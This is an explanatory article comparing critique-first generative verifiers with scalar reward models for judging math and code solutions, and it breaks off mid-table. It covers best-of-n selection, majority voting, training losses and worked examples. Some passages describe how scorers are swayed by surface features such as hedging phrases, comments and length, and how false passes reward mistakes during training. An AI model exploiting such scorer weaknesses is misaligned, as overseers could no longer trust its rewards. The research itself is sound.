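# Generative verifiers and scalar scorers: which catches more errors in math and code solutions

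## Choosing a correct solution, and the two kinds of verifier

A verifier is a language model that judges whether a proposed solution to a math or programming problem is correct. Researchers use verifiers to pick the best of many attempts at a problem and to reward good attempts while training another model. There are two competing designs. A scalar scorer reads the solution once and outputs only a number. A critique-first verifier writes out a check of the solution, usually step by step, and then gives its verdict. Researchers mostly classify scalar scorers as "discriminative reward models" and critique-first verifiers as "generative verifiers".

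A language model writes text piece by piece and chooses each piece partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can produce different solutions. The model that writes the solutions is the generator, and each attempt, with its reasoning and its final answer or code, is a candidate solution. On a hard problem, most candidates may be wrong and a few right, so a verifier is needed to pick out a correct one. If each candidate independently has probability p of being correct, at least one of n candidates is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 candidates and 95% for 300.

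In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempt each of 128 competition math problems 10,000 times. The model reached the right answer at least once within the first 100 attempts on 82.9% of the problems, and within 10,000 attempts on 98.44%. They also tested methods for selecting the right answer without looking at the answer key. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems to 41.41%. The selection methods often failed to choose a correct solution even when the model had produced one.

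Those methods were variants of two basic ones, best-of-n and majority vote. In best-of-n, a verifier scores each of n candidates, and the candidate with the highest score is selected. Majority vote, also called self-consistency, selects the most common final answer among the candidates without using a verifier.

### The problems and their labels

Most of the math experiments use two collections of problems. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 human-written word problems at grade-school level, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The hard part is reading the problem correctly and keeping track of the steps.

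MATH, a harder collection, was introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, covering seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus at five levels of difficulty. The researchers gave twenty of the problems to a few university students. One who did not like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Current models solve nearly all of MATH, but both collections remain useful for testing verifiers because every problem has a known answer and a weaker generator still produces many wrong solutions.

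Because the correct answer is known, a program can grade solutions automatically. In MATH, each solution puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the official answer, using rules that treat forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. The resulting outcome label records only whether the final answer is right. For programming problems, the label records whether the code passes its tests. Outcome labels are easy to produce and are used both to train verifiers and to grade them.

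The labels are also occasionally wrong. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are still labeled correct. To see how common this is, Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 of Llama's GSM8K solutions that had the right answer. The reasoning was sound in 96 and flawed in six. The other three were all for a single problem whose official answer was wrong. So on easy math, at least, a right answer is a fairly good sign of sound reasoning.

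Labels for code can err in the opposite direction, marking correct solutions as wrong. CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, includes solutions known to be correct. Brown and colleagues ran those solutions against the collection's own tests, and on 35 of the 122 problems they could check, some of the solutions failed. One cause was that a problem allowed several valid outputs but its tests accepted only one.

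### One wrong solution, two scores

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a GSM8K example that shows how the two designs can give different verdicts. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 a month each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. How much does he save?

In the correct calculation, the two bundled services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it. Adding Netflix brings the total to $26, so the saving is $60 − $26 = $34.

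The candidate solution doesn't account for the word "each". It takes 80% of $10 to price the whole bundle at $8, adds $10 for Netflix to get $18, and subtracts that from $60 to conclude that Tim saves $42. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the third line with the wording of the problem.

The scalar scorer gave this solution 0.999 on a scale where 1 means certainly correct. The critique-first verifier checked it line by line, accepting the cable and Netflix prices but marking the bundle price as incorrect. It then corrected that line: $10 plus $10 is $20, and 20% off makes $16. From this it calculated a total of $26 and a saving of $34, and it ended with the verdict "No". Its score was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues compute this score by sampling several critiques of the same solution, 32 by default, and averaging their verdicts. We call this procedure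 critique voting.

A verifier makes a false pass when it accepts a wrong solution, as the scalar scorer did here, and a false alarm when it rejects a correct one. The paper's appendix also includes false alarms. In one problem, Joey loses 8 pounds in four weeks, and Sandy needs four weeks to lose what Joey loses in one. Sandy therefore needs sixteen weeks to lose 8 pounds. The candidate solution gets sixteen, but the scalar scorer gave it a score of 0.04.

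Accepting or rejecting solutions requires a cutoff, and 0.5 is the natural choice. Best-of-n has no cutoff and picks the highest-scoring solution, so the harm from a wrong score depends on how the other solutions in the pool score. If the incorrect $42 solution scores 0.999, a correct solution has to score even higher to be chosen, so a single confident false pass can lead to a wrong choice even when the pool contains correct solutions. If the $42 solution scored 0.0015, it would lose to almost any other solution.

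The cable problem shows what can happen but says very little about how often it happens, because Zhang and colleagues picked it to illustrate their own method. The project page for *Generative Verifiers* includes two more examples, and the critique-first verifier does better on those as well. In all fifteen worked examples in the appendix, the scalar scorer lands on the wrong side of 0.5 and the critique-first verifier reaches the right verdict. A random sample of test problems would look very different, since a scalar scorer that was always wrong could be made accurate by reversing its verdicts. Estimating how often each verifier is right requires experiments on whole test sets.

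### What selection can gain

A verifier can only choose among the candidates the generator produces, so even a perfect verifier cannot select a correct solution if there is none. Best-of-n accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which Brown and colleagues call coverage.

The gap under that ceiling was very large for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but is much smaller for more recent models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 questions from recent math competitions. At least one of the 16 responses was correct in 87.7% of cases, and majority vote was right in 78.4%. A perfect verifier would have added 9.3 percentage points, and no method that only selects among the responses could have solved the remaining 12.3% of cases. When the vote was wrong,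 the right answer was present in 43% of cases (confidence interval 32% to 56%), so most of the time there was probably no correct answer to select.

The 78.4% also shows why majority vote is such a difficult rival. It needs only the samples themselves, with no training data or second model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method, proposed a simple reason why it should work. There are many ways to go wrong on a problem, so wrong solutions tend to end in different answers, while correct solutions end in the same one even when they take different routes. On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

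By the same reasoning, voting fails when too many candidates make the same mistake. If "each" is an easy word to miss, many candidates will miss it and answer 42. Drawing more samples does not help in that case, because it only gives a more reliable estimate of the generator's most common answer, which is wrong. This accounts for the plateau that Brown and colleagues found in majority vote at around 100 samples, because a rare correct solution adds to coverage without changing which answer is most common.

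Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, separated the two situations. A small model wrote 32 candidates for each GSM8K problem, and Korman kept the 472 problems that had both right and wrong candidates. On the 331 where most candidates were correct, the vote picked a right answer 99.7% of the time and a verifier did so 92.7% of the time. On the other 141, the vote was right 19.3% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random, and the verifier was right 38.3% of the time. Over all 472, the two were about even, at 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for the vote. Korman's verifier measures how probable the candidate's reasoning is given its answer, so it is neither of the two kinds compared here, but the pattern should carry over to them. A verifier is useful on problems where the generator is usually wrong and occasionally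 right, and on the others it mostly risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

So a verifier should beat the vote on the same candidates, because beating random choice doesn't show much. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) notes that when every method chooses from one fixed pool, any difference in the results comes from the scoring. Beating the vote can be surprisingly hard. In one of their side experiments, Ma and Zhang had the model that wrote the solutions judge the five most common answers four times each. They overturned the vote only if the model rejected the winning answer every time and accepted a single alternative every time. This raised accuracy by 0.1 of a percentage point.

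The two approaches can be combined by weighting each candidate's vote in proportion to its verifier score. But as Wang and colleagues note, voting requires final answers from a fixed set, so that a program can count matches. Two correct programs or proofs for the same task are rarely identical, so for these tasks the choice is between a verifier and a mechanical check, such as running tests.

### Verifiers as a source of reward

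Selection is easier to measure, but verifier quality may matter more in training. In reinforcement learning, the generator attempts a problem, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. For math with known answers, the reward can come from the answer key alone, the standard set-up that Korman describes. Where there is no key, or where the reasoning matters as well as the answer, a verifier can supply the reward instead. Zhang and colleagues left testing this with their own verifiers to future work.

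A false pass does more harm in training than in selection, where it spoils only one answer to one problem. In training, it rewards the generator for the mistake, so a model that earned 0.999 for pricing two subscriptions as one becomes more likely to repeat the error and be rewarded again. False alarms also do harm, because they steer the generator away from sound reasoning. But a generator that loses reward on one correct solution can still earn it on another, whereas nothing corrects a false pass that recurs on the same kind of mistake. This is an argument from how training works rather than a measured result, and the size of the effect would depend on how consistently the verifier makes the same error.

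Cobbe and colleagues had their verifier, a scalar scorer, choose from increasingly large pools of candidate solutions. Results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem, then began to decline. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A large enough pool will contain some of these, and best-of-n selects them. Training also searches for solutions that score well, and it makes far more than 400 attempts.

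## How a scalar scorer judges a solution, and which errors it misses

The scorer in that experiment was a language model with a small change at its output end, and researchers still build scalar scorers this way. The model takes as input the problem followed by the candidate solution, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the model updates that list using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the final token's list (its hidden state) can therefore carry information about the whole problem and solution.

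In a model that writes text, an output layer turns this hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those scores. In a scalar scorer, a small "head" turns the hidden state into one number, so scoring takes a single forward pass, or one run from input to output. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long derivation gets no more successive operations than a one-line sum.

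The head can be very simple. Cobbe and colleagues kept the output layer but reserved one special token for the verdict. They took that token's score, multiplied it by one learned number and added another. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead replaced the output layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a two-layer network.

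### The two training losses

A loss is a number that measures how far the scorer's outputs are from the labels, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. The more common loss for math is binary cross-entropy, which Zhang and colleagues used for their scalar scorer:

L = −mean[log r(x, y⁺)] − mean[log(1 − r(x, y⁻))]

Here x is a problem, y⁺ is a correct candidate and y⁻ is a wrong one, and each mean runs over all the training examples of that type. The score r(x, y) = σ(z) estimates the probability that y is correct, where z is the raw output of the head and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. More confident mistakes add more to the loss. Before averaging, a wrong solution that scores 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that scores 0.999 adds 6.9.

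The alternative is the Bradley-Terry ranking loss, which compares correct solutions with wrong ones. Montgomery and colleagues used this version:

L = −(1 / (|P| |N|)) Σ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (λ/2) mean(r²)

P is the set of correct solutions in a group, N is the set of wrong ones, and |P| and |N| are their sizes. The sum runs over every pair of a correct solution i and a wrong solution j, with raw scores rᵢ and rⱼ. Four correct and six wrong solutions give 24 pairs. The term σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) is the scorer's probability that i ranks above j. The last term, with weight λ, keeps the scores close to zero.

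Apart from that last term, only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. A score trained this way is therefore not a probability, so a cutoff of 0.5 has no special meaning. Best-of-n can still use these scores because it only needs a ranking.

Developers also use ranking losses to train general preference scorers on pairs of responses in which a person or another model picked the better one. The preferred response isn't always correct. Several of the experiments below tested these scorers, so their results are only limited evidence about scorers trained on correctness.

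### Where the design comes from

Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained a generator on GSM8K for only two passes through the data, because its solutions became less varied after that. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A program labeled each solution by its final answer, and the scorer trained on the labeled solutions for one pass. The loss was the squared difference between score and label, though they found that using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference.

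At test time, the scorer chose among 100 candidates per problem. With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator and scorer slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model answering once, so the scorer improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. With small training sets, the scorer didn't help.

Cobbe and colleagues also compared a scorer that gave one prediction at the end of the solution with one that gave a prediction after every token. The end-only scorer learned faster but soon began to overfit, and the every-token scorer overtook it. They guessed that predicting after every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning rather than memorize final answers. But dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, brought the end-only scorer to a similar level. So the every-token scorer's advantage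 may have had more to do with overfitting in general than with attention to the reasoning.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" found that a large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer, and that scorers much smaller than the generator still worked well. The paper suggests that the scorer may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking thoroughly.

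### Why errors might get through

A scalar scorer may miss errors because it scores a solution in a single pass. It can't write down intermediate results, as a person checking a long calculation would, so each result has to be available inside the model by the layer that needs it.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this in four small language models. The researchers had the models judge whether short solutions involving the sum of two single-digit numbers were valid, then traced which internal components drove the verdict. These components were in the lower and middle layers and compared the numbers in the solution with each other. The models did most of the addition in higher layers, so the check could not use the result. When the researchers fed activity from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models detected errors much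 better.

In the basic test, an error made two numbers disagree, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B judged about 99% of these cases correctly, which it could have done just by comparing the two numbers. If both numbers were 16, comparing them would not reveal the error. These results are probably the best evidence for the single-pass explanation, but they come from very simple sums, and none of the models tested was a trained scorer.

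The labels are another possible cause. An outcome label covers the whole solution, so a solution that goes wrong in line seven gets the same label as one that goes wrong in line one. The scorer has to infer from many examples what wrong solutions have in common. It also learns from some solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which the program labels correct.

Estimates of how common such solutions are vary widely. Brown and colleagues found six among 105 on GSM8K. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) puts the share at 26.28% of right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the language model Claude as judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning are extremely rare on 500 MATH problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing each solution with a reference. Differences in the generators, the problems and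 the strictness of the judges may each explain part of the gap. If the low estimates are right, these wrong labels can't account for many missed errors, and the main weakness of outcome labels is that they don't locate the mistake.

A scorer may also learn features that merely accompany correctness. *RRM* (2024) notes that if 80% of the winning responses in the training data are longer, a scorer can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. A scorer could rely on fluent writing or a familiar layout in the same way. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of the time went on editing. The candidate solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%, but the right answer is 20%. The scalar scorer gave it 0.841. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because 12% looks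 like a sensible percentage, but they didn't test this.

None of these explanations can be complete. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) studies step scorers, which train on a label for each step and so learn where errors are. Both those that give only numbers and those that write critiques often overrate steps that are plausible but wrong. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which most steps are correct. That can't be the whole cause either, since Zhang and colleagues trained their scalar scorer on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and it still made confident mistakes.

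### What happens when the input changes

A more direct way to find out what a scorer uses is to change part of its input and see what happens to the score. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with four scorers in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. One was trained on outcome labels, and the other three were step scorers, from which they used only the score given after the last step. In different tests, they removed the problem statement, removed some of the solution's steps, paired solutions with the wrong problems, or replaced the numbers in the problem with random ones.

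Removing the problem changed the scores surprisingly little, while altering its numbers changed them much more. Xu and colleagues conclude that scorers mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that removing the problem has "minimal impact". Their best-of-n results, averaged over four math collections, only partly support this:

| Scorer and pool | No selection | Normal input | Problem removed | Wrong problem |
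|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork step scorer (1.5B), best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama outcome scorer (8B), best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

Selecting solutions with the Skywork scorer gained only 2.1 percentage points, and removing the problem reduced that gain by 0.4 points. With the Llama scorer, the gain fell from 10.4 points to 7.4, so close to 30% of it depended on having the problem. The remaining 70% is still a lot for a scorer that isn't given the question. One reason may be that solutions tend to repeat the relevant facts, so part of the problem remains after the researchers delete it.

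With the wrong problem attached, the Llama scorer did slightly worse than no selection. So scorers do compare the solution with the problem when they have it, and they seem especially sensitive to whether the numbers match. This could explain misses like the cable-subscription example, where every price matches the problem and only the word "each" is missing. Xu and colleagues didn't test that kind of error.

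The same experiments are the best evidence that scorers use the intermediate steps. Deleting all the steps and keeping only the final answer changed the scores more than any other deletion. For the Llama scorer, removing the first half of the steps lowered best-of-8 accuracy from 35.2% to 32.2%, as much as removing the problem did. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, note that an outcome-trained scorer receives the full solution and can use the intermediate reasoning to predict whether the answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues also show a hand-picked example in which their scorer correctly gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

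This shows that scores depend on more than the final answer, but not that they reflect whether the steps are valid. Deleting half a solution also makes it shorter and less coherent, and either change could affect the score.

### Length, hedging and comments

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied whether length affects math scores. For each GSM8K question, they collected a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. If length had no effect, a scorer would prefer the concise and wordy correct answers to the wrong one equally often. They tested five general preference scorers, and all showed a significant difference between the two rates.

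The direction of the bias varied, however. The oldest scorer performed at chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Step scorers can have a length bias too. *CoLD* (2025) separated length from quality in a controlled test and found that longer steps got higher scores.

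Fein and colleagues then removed the length signal from the scorers' hidden states. They averaged the last hidden states for wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector p. For any new hidden state h, they passed h − (p·h)p to the head, which removes the part of h along p. On new GSM8K questions with 64 candidates each, this cut the average size of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same question from 0.076 to 0.007. Best-of-64 accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correlation was small to begin with, so length probably explains few of the wrong choices in ordinary pools.

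Hedging had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the scorers' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average across four sets of math and knowledge questions. This could matter for math solutions that include honest doubts, although solutions from the same generator may hedge in similar ways.

In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) varied the correctness of code and the presence of comments independently. They took 353 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and made four versions of each solution, correct or buggy, with or without comments. Each bug was a single small change, such as raising numbers to the fourth power when the task was to cube them. They confirmed every label with unit tests. A small preference scorer ranked uncommented correct code above commented buggy code 50.7% of the time, no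 better than chance. When the correct code had the comments instead, it ranked higher 61.5% of the time.

Adding a docstring and comments to buggy code raised this scorer's score by 0.154 on average, about as much as fixing the bug in uncommented code did (0.158). But a single bare comment line lowered the score, and a larger scorer from the same family had the opposite bias, so the experiment doesn't show that scorers in general rate commented code higher. It does show that harmless changes in appearance can outweigh a real bug, at least for a scorer that is poor at telling correct code from incorrect code.

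Superficial changes can also mislead more capable scorers. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models on edits that shouldn't change the ranking, including shortening variable names and removing spaces in both programs of a pair. Some edits pushed accuracy below chance. The problem isn't limited to scalar scorers. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that none of the language models prompted to judge code was resistant to superficial changes.

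### How taking the maximum picks overrated solutions

A scorer that rarely overrates wrong solutions can still do badly in best-of-n. Suppose half of the candidates for a problem are correct, and one in 500 is a wrong solution that the scorer rates above every correct one. The scorer rates all the other wrong solutions below every correct one, so it ranks a random correct candidate above a random wrong one 99.6% of the time. But best-of-n picks an overrated solution whenever the n candidates include one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.998^n, which is 2% for 10 candidates, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000.

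Let c(s) be the share of a problem's candidates with score s that are correct. Best-of-n picks the candidate with the highest score, so its chance of being right is c at that score. A larger pool raises the highest score. More candidates therefore help if c keeps rising up to the top of the range, even if the scores are noisy, but they eventually hurt if the highest scores belong mostly to wrong solutions. A scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to which case applies, because so few solutions score that high.

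This would explain the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates. Montgomery and colleagues provide a clearer test because they applied different selection rules to the same scores. Their generator wrote solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest. On the 2024 problems, a single solution was right 67.0% of the time, best-of-32 reached 79.1%, and majority vote reached 83.4%. Weighting each vote by the candidate's score raised accuracy to 85.6%. On the 2025 problems, best-of-32 reached 60.8%, majority vote 66.6%, and the weighted vote 68.8%.

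The scores therefore contained useful information that the vote lacked, but best-of-n relied on one extreme score, which hurt more than the information helped. In a weighted vote, an overrated wrong solution competes with the combined scores of all the candidates that reached the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues had found a similar remedy, letting only the highest-scoring candidates vote. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

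## How a verifier learns to write a critique before its verdict

A language model doesn't need a scoring head to judge a solution, because it can answer a question about it. Zhang and colleagues built their verifiers on this idea. The simplest version, the direct verifier, reads the problem and the candidate solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Training teaches it to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token:

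r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

Here x is the problem, y is the candidate and I is the question. The probability is more useful than the word because best-of-n often has to choose among candidates that would all get a "Yes".

A direct verifier is closer to a scalar scorer than it looks. Both make a single pass over the solution and output one number. If the output layer gives "Yes" a raw score of a and "No" a raw score of b, and every other token is very unlikely, then

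p(Yes) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b)

which has the same form as the scalar scorer's σ(z). In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the direct verifier did about as well as the scalar scorer or slightly better. Most of the gain over scalar scoring therefore came with the written critique.

### Adding the critique

A critique-first verifier gets a different prompt, "Let's verify step by step", and writes a critique v one token at a time. The yes-or-no question comes after the critique, and the score is again the probability of "Yes":

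v ∼ p(· | x, y, J)

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, J, v, I)

J is the new prompt, and the first line means that the verifier samples v at random from the critiques it might write. The critique is part of the verifier's input by the time it gives a verdict, so it can read back its own intermediate results, which a scalar scorer can't do. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that language models "need tokens to think, even for verification".

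Critique voting averages this score over K critiques:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, J, vᵢ, I)

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts, so a low-probability "Yes" adds less than a high-probability one.

Training uses the ordinary loss for language models:

L(D) = −mean[Σₜ log p(wₜ | u, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)]

The mean is taken over the examples in a dataset D. Each example has an input u and a target text w, which the model learns to produce token by token. The direct verifier's target is a single word, while the critique-first verifier's target is a whole critique that ends in a verdict. A wrong solution therefore comes with text about where it goes wrong, which an outcome label can't provide. This also makes the gain over the direct verifier harder to explain, because the critique-first verifier both learns from much richer training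 data and writes out its reasoning at test time.

The full training loss mixes checking with solving:

total loss = L(V) + λ L(S)

V contains the verification examples, and S contains problems paired with correct solutions, so the same model is trained to write solutions as well as judge them. λ sets the weight of solution writing, and Zhang and colleagues used 1/4 for GSM8K.

### Training critiques without human writers

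Human-written critiques are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write them. Gemini first wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 GSM8K training problems, and the researchers sampled at most 16 correct and 16 wrong ones per problem. They then prompted Gemini to act as a math teacher, check each sampled solution step by step and finish with "Yes" or "No". They used these critiques to train verifiers from Google's Gemma family, which are smaller open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

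A program can compare each verdict with the outcome label and discard the critiques whose verdicts are wrong. This filter is weak on its own because a random guess passes half the time. Suppose the grader can judge 40% of the solutions and guesses on the rest. Out of 100 critiques, 40 pass on merit and 30 by luck, so 43% of the surviving critiques are lucky guesses with unreliable reasons. If the grader can judge 80% of the solutions, 80 pass on merit and 10 by luck, and the share of lucky guesses falls to 11%. The filter removes half of the guesses in both cases, so the quality of the surviving critiques depends mostly on how often the grader has to guess.

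Zhang and colleagues gave the grader a reference solution: another model-written solution that had reached the right final answer. Comparing two solutions is easier than finding a mistake unaided, and this method needs no model stronger than the one being graded. The verifier never sees the reference in training or at test time, so it has to learn to write the same kind of critique from only the problem and the candidate solution.

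The trained verifier's critiques still show signs of this method. The grading prompt labels the reference "Expected Answer", and in most of the published examples the verifier writes "Expected Answer:" and then its own version of a step. It seems to have learned to redo the steps and compare the results. That is a sensible way to check a calculation, but the redone step may itself be wrong.

Showing the grader the reference also makes the verdict filter less informative. If the candidate's answer is 42 and the reference's is 34, the grader can conclude "No" without finding the mistake, and may blame the wrong line. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used much the same method in *Critique to Verify*, as a first stage before reinforcement learning. They told the grader, a 7-billion-parameter model, to use the reference without mentioning it, and discarded critiques with wrong verdicts. They then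 checked samples of 30 surviving critiques by hand and judged the content correct in 80.0% of one sample and 76.7% of another. With samples this small, the true share could be from about 60% to 90%, but a fair number of faulty critiques clearly get through the filter.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the choice of filter matters. One filter kept a critique if its final verdict agreed with the outcome label, and the other kept it if its judgments of the individual steps agreed with step labels. The step filter kept 65,000 critiques and the verdict filter 128,000, yet the step-filtered critiques produced a substantially better verifier. The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to guide a search for solutions, so the effect might be larger or smaller in best-of-n.

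However, step labels are much harder to get than outcome labels, and researchers still filter on verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the critiques of MATH solutions in the data release *sc-genrm-scaling*, and they were filtered this way.

Zhang and colleagues added a second filter to deal with wrong outcome labels. They kept a solution's critiques only if more than half of all its critiques agreed with the label. If a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, most critiques may reject it, and the filter then removes it from the training set. The filter probably also removes some of the most useful training examples, which are wrong solutions with errors so subtle that Gemini usually misses them even with the reference.

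To see how well the method works with error-free critiques, Zhang and colleagues also trained verifiers on two string-manipulation tasks, for which a program can write the critiques. In one task, the generator sorts words alphabetically, and the verifier checks each neighboring pair in its critique. Given "apple, courage, cell", it finds that "apple" and "courage" are in order but "courage" and "cell" are not. This verifier selected solutions almost as well as a perfect verifier would. The error-free critiques may explain part of that result, but checking alphabetical order is also much simpler than checking a math word problem.

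### Which parts of the recipe matter

Showing Gemini reference solutions while it wrote the training critiques removed about a third of the failures on GSM8K test problems. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier choosing among 16 candidates, Zhang and colleagues solved 91.7% of the problems when Gemini had seen a reference and 87.8% when it had not. Some of the remaining failures may be problems with no correct candidate.

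Training on two or four critiques of each solution instead of one also made the verifier better at classifying single solutions and at best-of-16 selection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the variety keeps the verifier from fitting the mistakes in any one critique. Raising the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 32 also helped. In these tests, the verifier wrote only one critique per candidate, so the improvement came from training, not from averaging more critiques at test time.

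Adding solution writing to the training data improved both direct and critique-first verifiers on every task tested. This may be because a verifier that redoes the steps needs to be able to solve the problem. But too much solution writing hurt. In a GSM8K test of the direct verifier with five values of λ from 0 to 1, 1/4 worked well, though all five settings solved roughly 88% to 90% of the problems, so the exact value mattered little. Training on critiques as well as solutions also made the model better at solving problems, especially on the string tasks.

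The trained Gemma verifiers also selected solutions better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did when it graded without a reference, even though Gemini had written their training critiques. The references and the filter both depend on the answer key, so the training critiques contain information that Gemini doesn't have when it grades alone.

### Two mistakes that the critiques caught

One of the mistakes is in the song-writing problem, where the solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%. The scalar scorer gave this solution 0.8414, and the critique-first verifier gave it 0.2498.

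The published critique accepts the first step, that recording took 2 hours. It then wrongly rejects the second step, the total of 7.5 hours, because 90 minutes "should be converted to hours first". The solution had already converted it, since its sum is 4 + 2 + 1.5. The critique finds the real mistake in the third step, where the editing time also has to be in hours, so the share is 1.5 / 7.5 × 100 = 20%. Its verdict is "No".

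The critique reached the right verdict and found the real error, but it also rejected a correct step. A filter on verdicts would keep this critique for training, while a filter on step labels would discard it. The critique also missed that the faulty line contains an arithmetic error, since 90 / 7.5 × 100 is 1,200, not 12.

The other example comes from MATH, although both verifiers had trained only on GSM8K. A line is given by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t, and the task is to write it as y = mx + b. The solution correctly finds t = (x − 8)/2 and substitutes it into the second equation:

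y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2

This expands to −1 + (3/2)x − 12, or (3/2)x − 13, but the solution gets (3/2)x − 23/2. That line looks plausible, so a verifier has to do the expansion to catch the mistake. In its critique, the generative verifier accepts the first two steps, expands the expression itself, gets (3/2)x − 13 and rejects the solution. The scalar scorer gave the solution a score of 0.827.

The critique-first verifier narrowly rejected the solution, with an average score of 0.438 (14/32 before rounding). That average would result if 14 of the 32 critiques had accepted the solution outright and 18 had rejected it. The paper includes one of the critiques that rejected it. If each new critique had a 44% chance of accepting the solution, a new batch of 32 would average 0.5 or more about 30% of the time. For the song-writing solution, the same calculation gives a probability well under 1%.

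Correct solutions can also score near the middle. The critique-first verifier gave only 0.5131 to the correct solution about Joey and Sandy's weight loss. Best-of-n compares only solutions to the same problem, but if a right and a wrong solution to one problem scored this close together, another batch of critiques could easily reverse their order.

### When more critiques help

The case for critique voting is clearest when the critiques make independent mistakes. Suppose each critique of a candidate reaches the right verdict with probability p. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number K, the probability is

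Σ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than K/2

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j critiques out of K. If p is below one half, the same formula works against the verifier, and three critiques at 40% give a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

In practice, p differs between candidates, because some errors are easier to see than others. The table shows how often the majority is right in four hypothetical cases:

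| Chance that a single critique is right | 1 critique | 3 critiques | 5 critiques | 31 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every candidate | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% for every candidate | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 12.8% |
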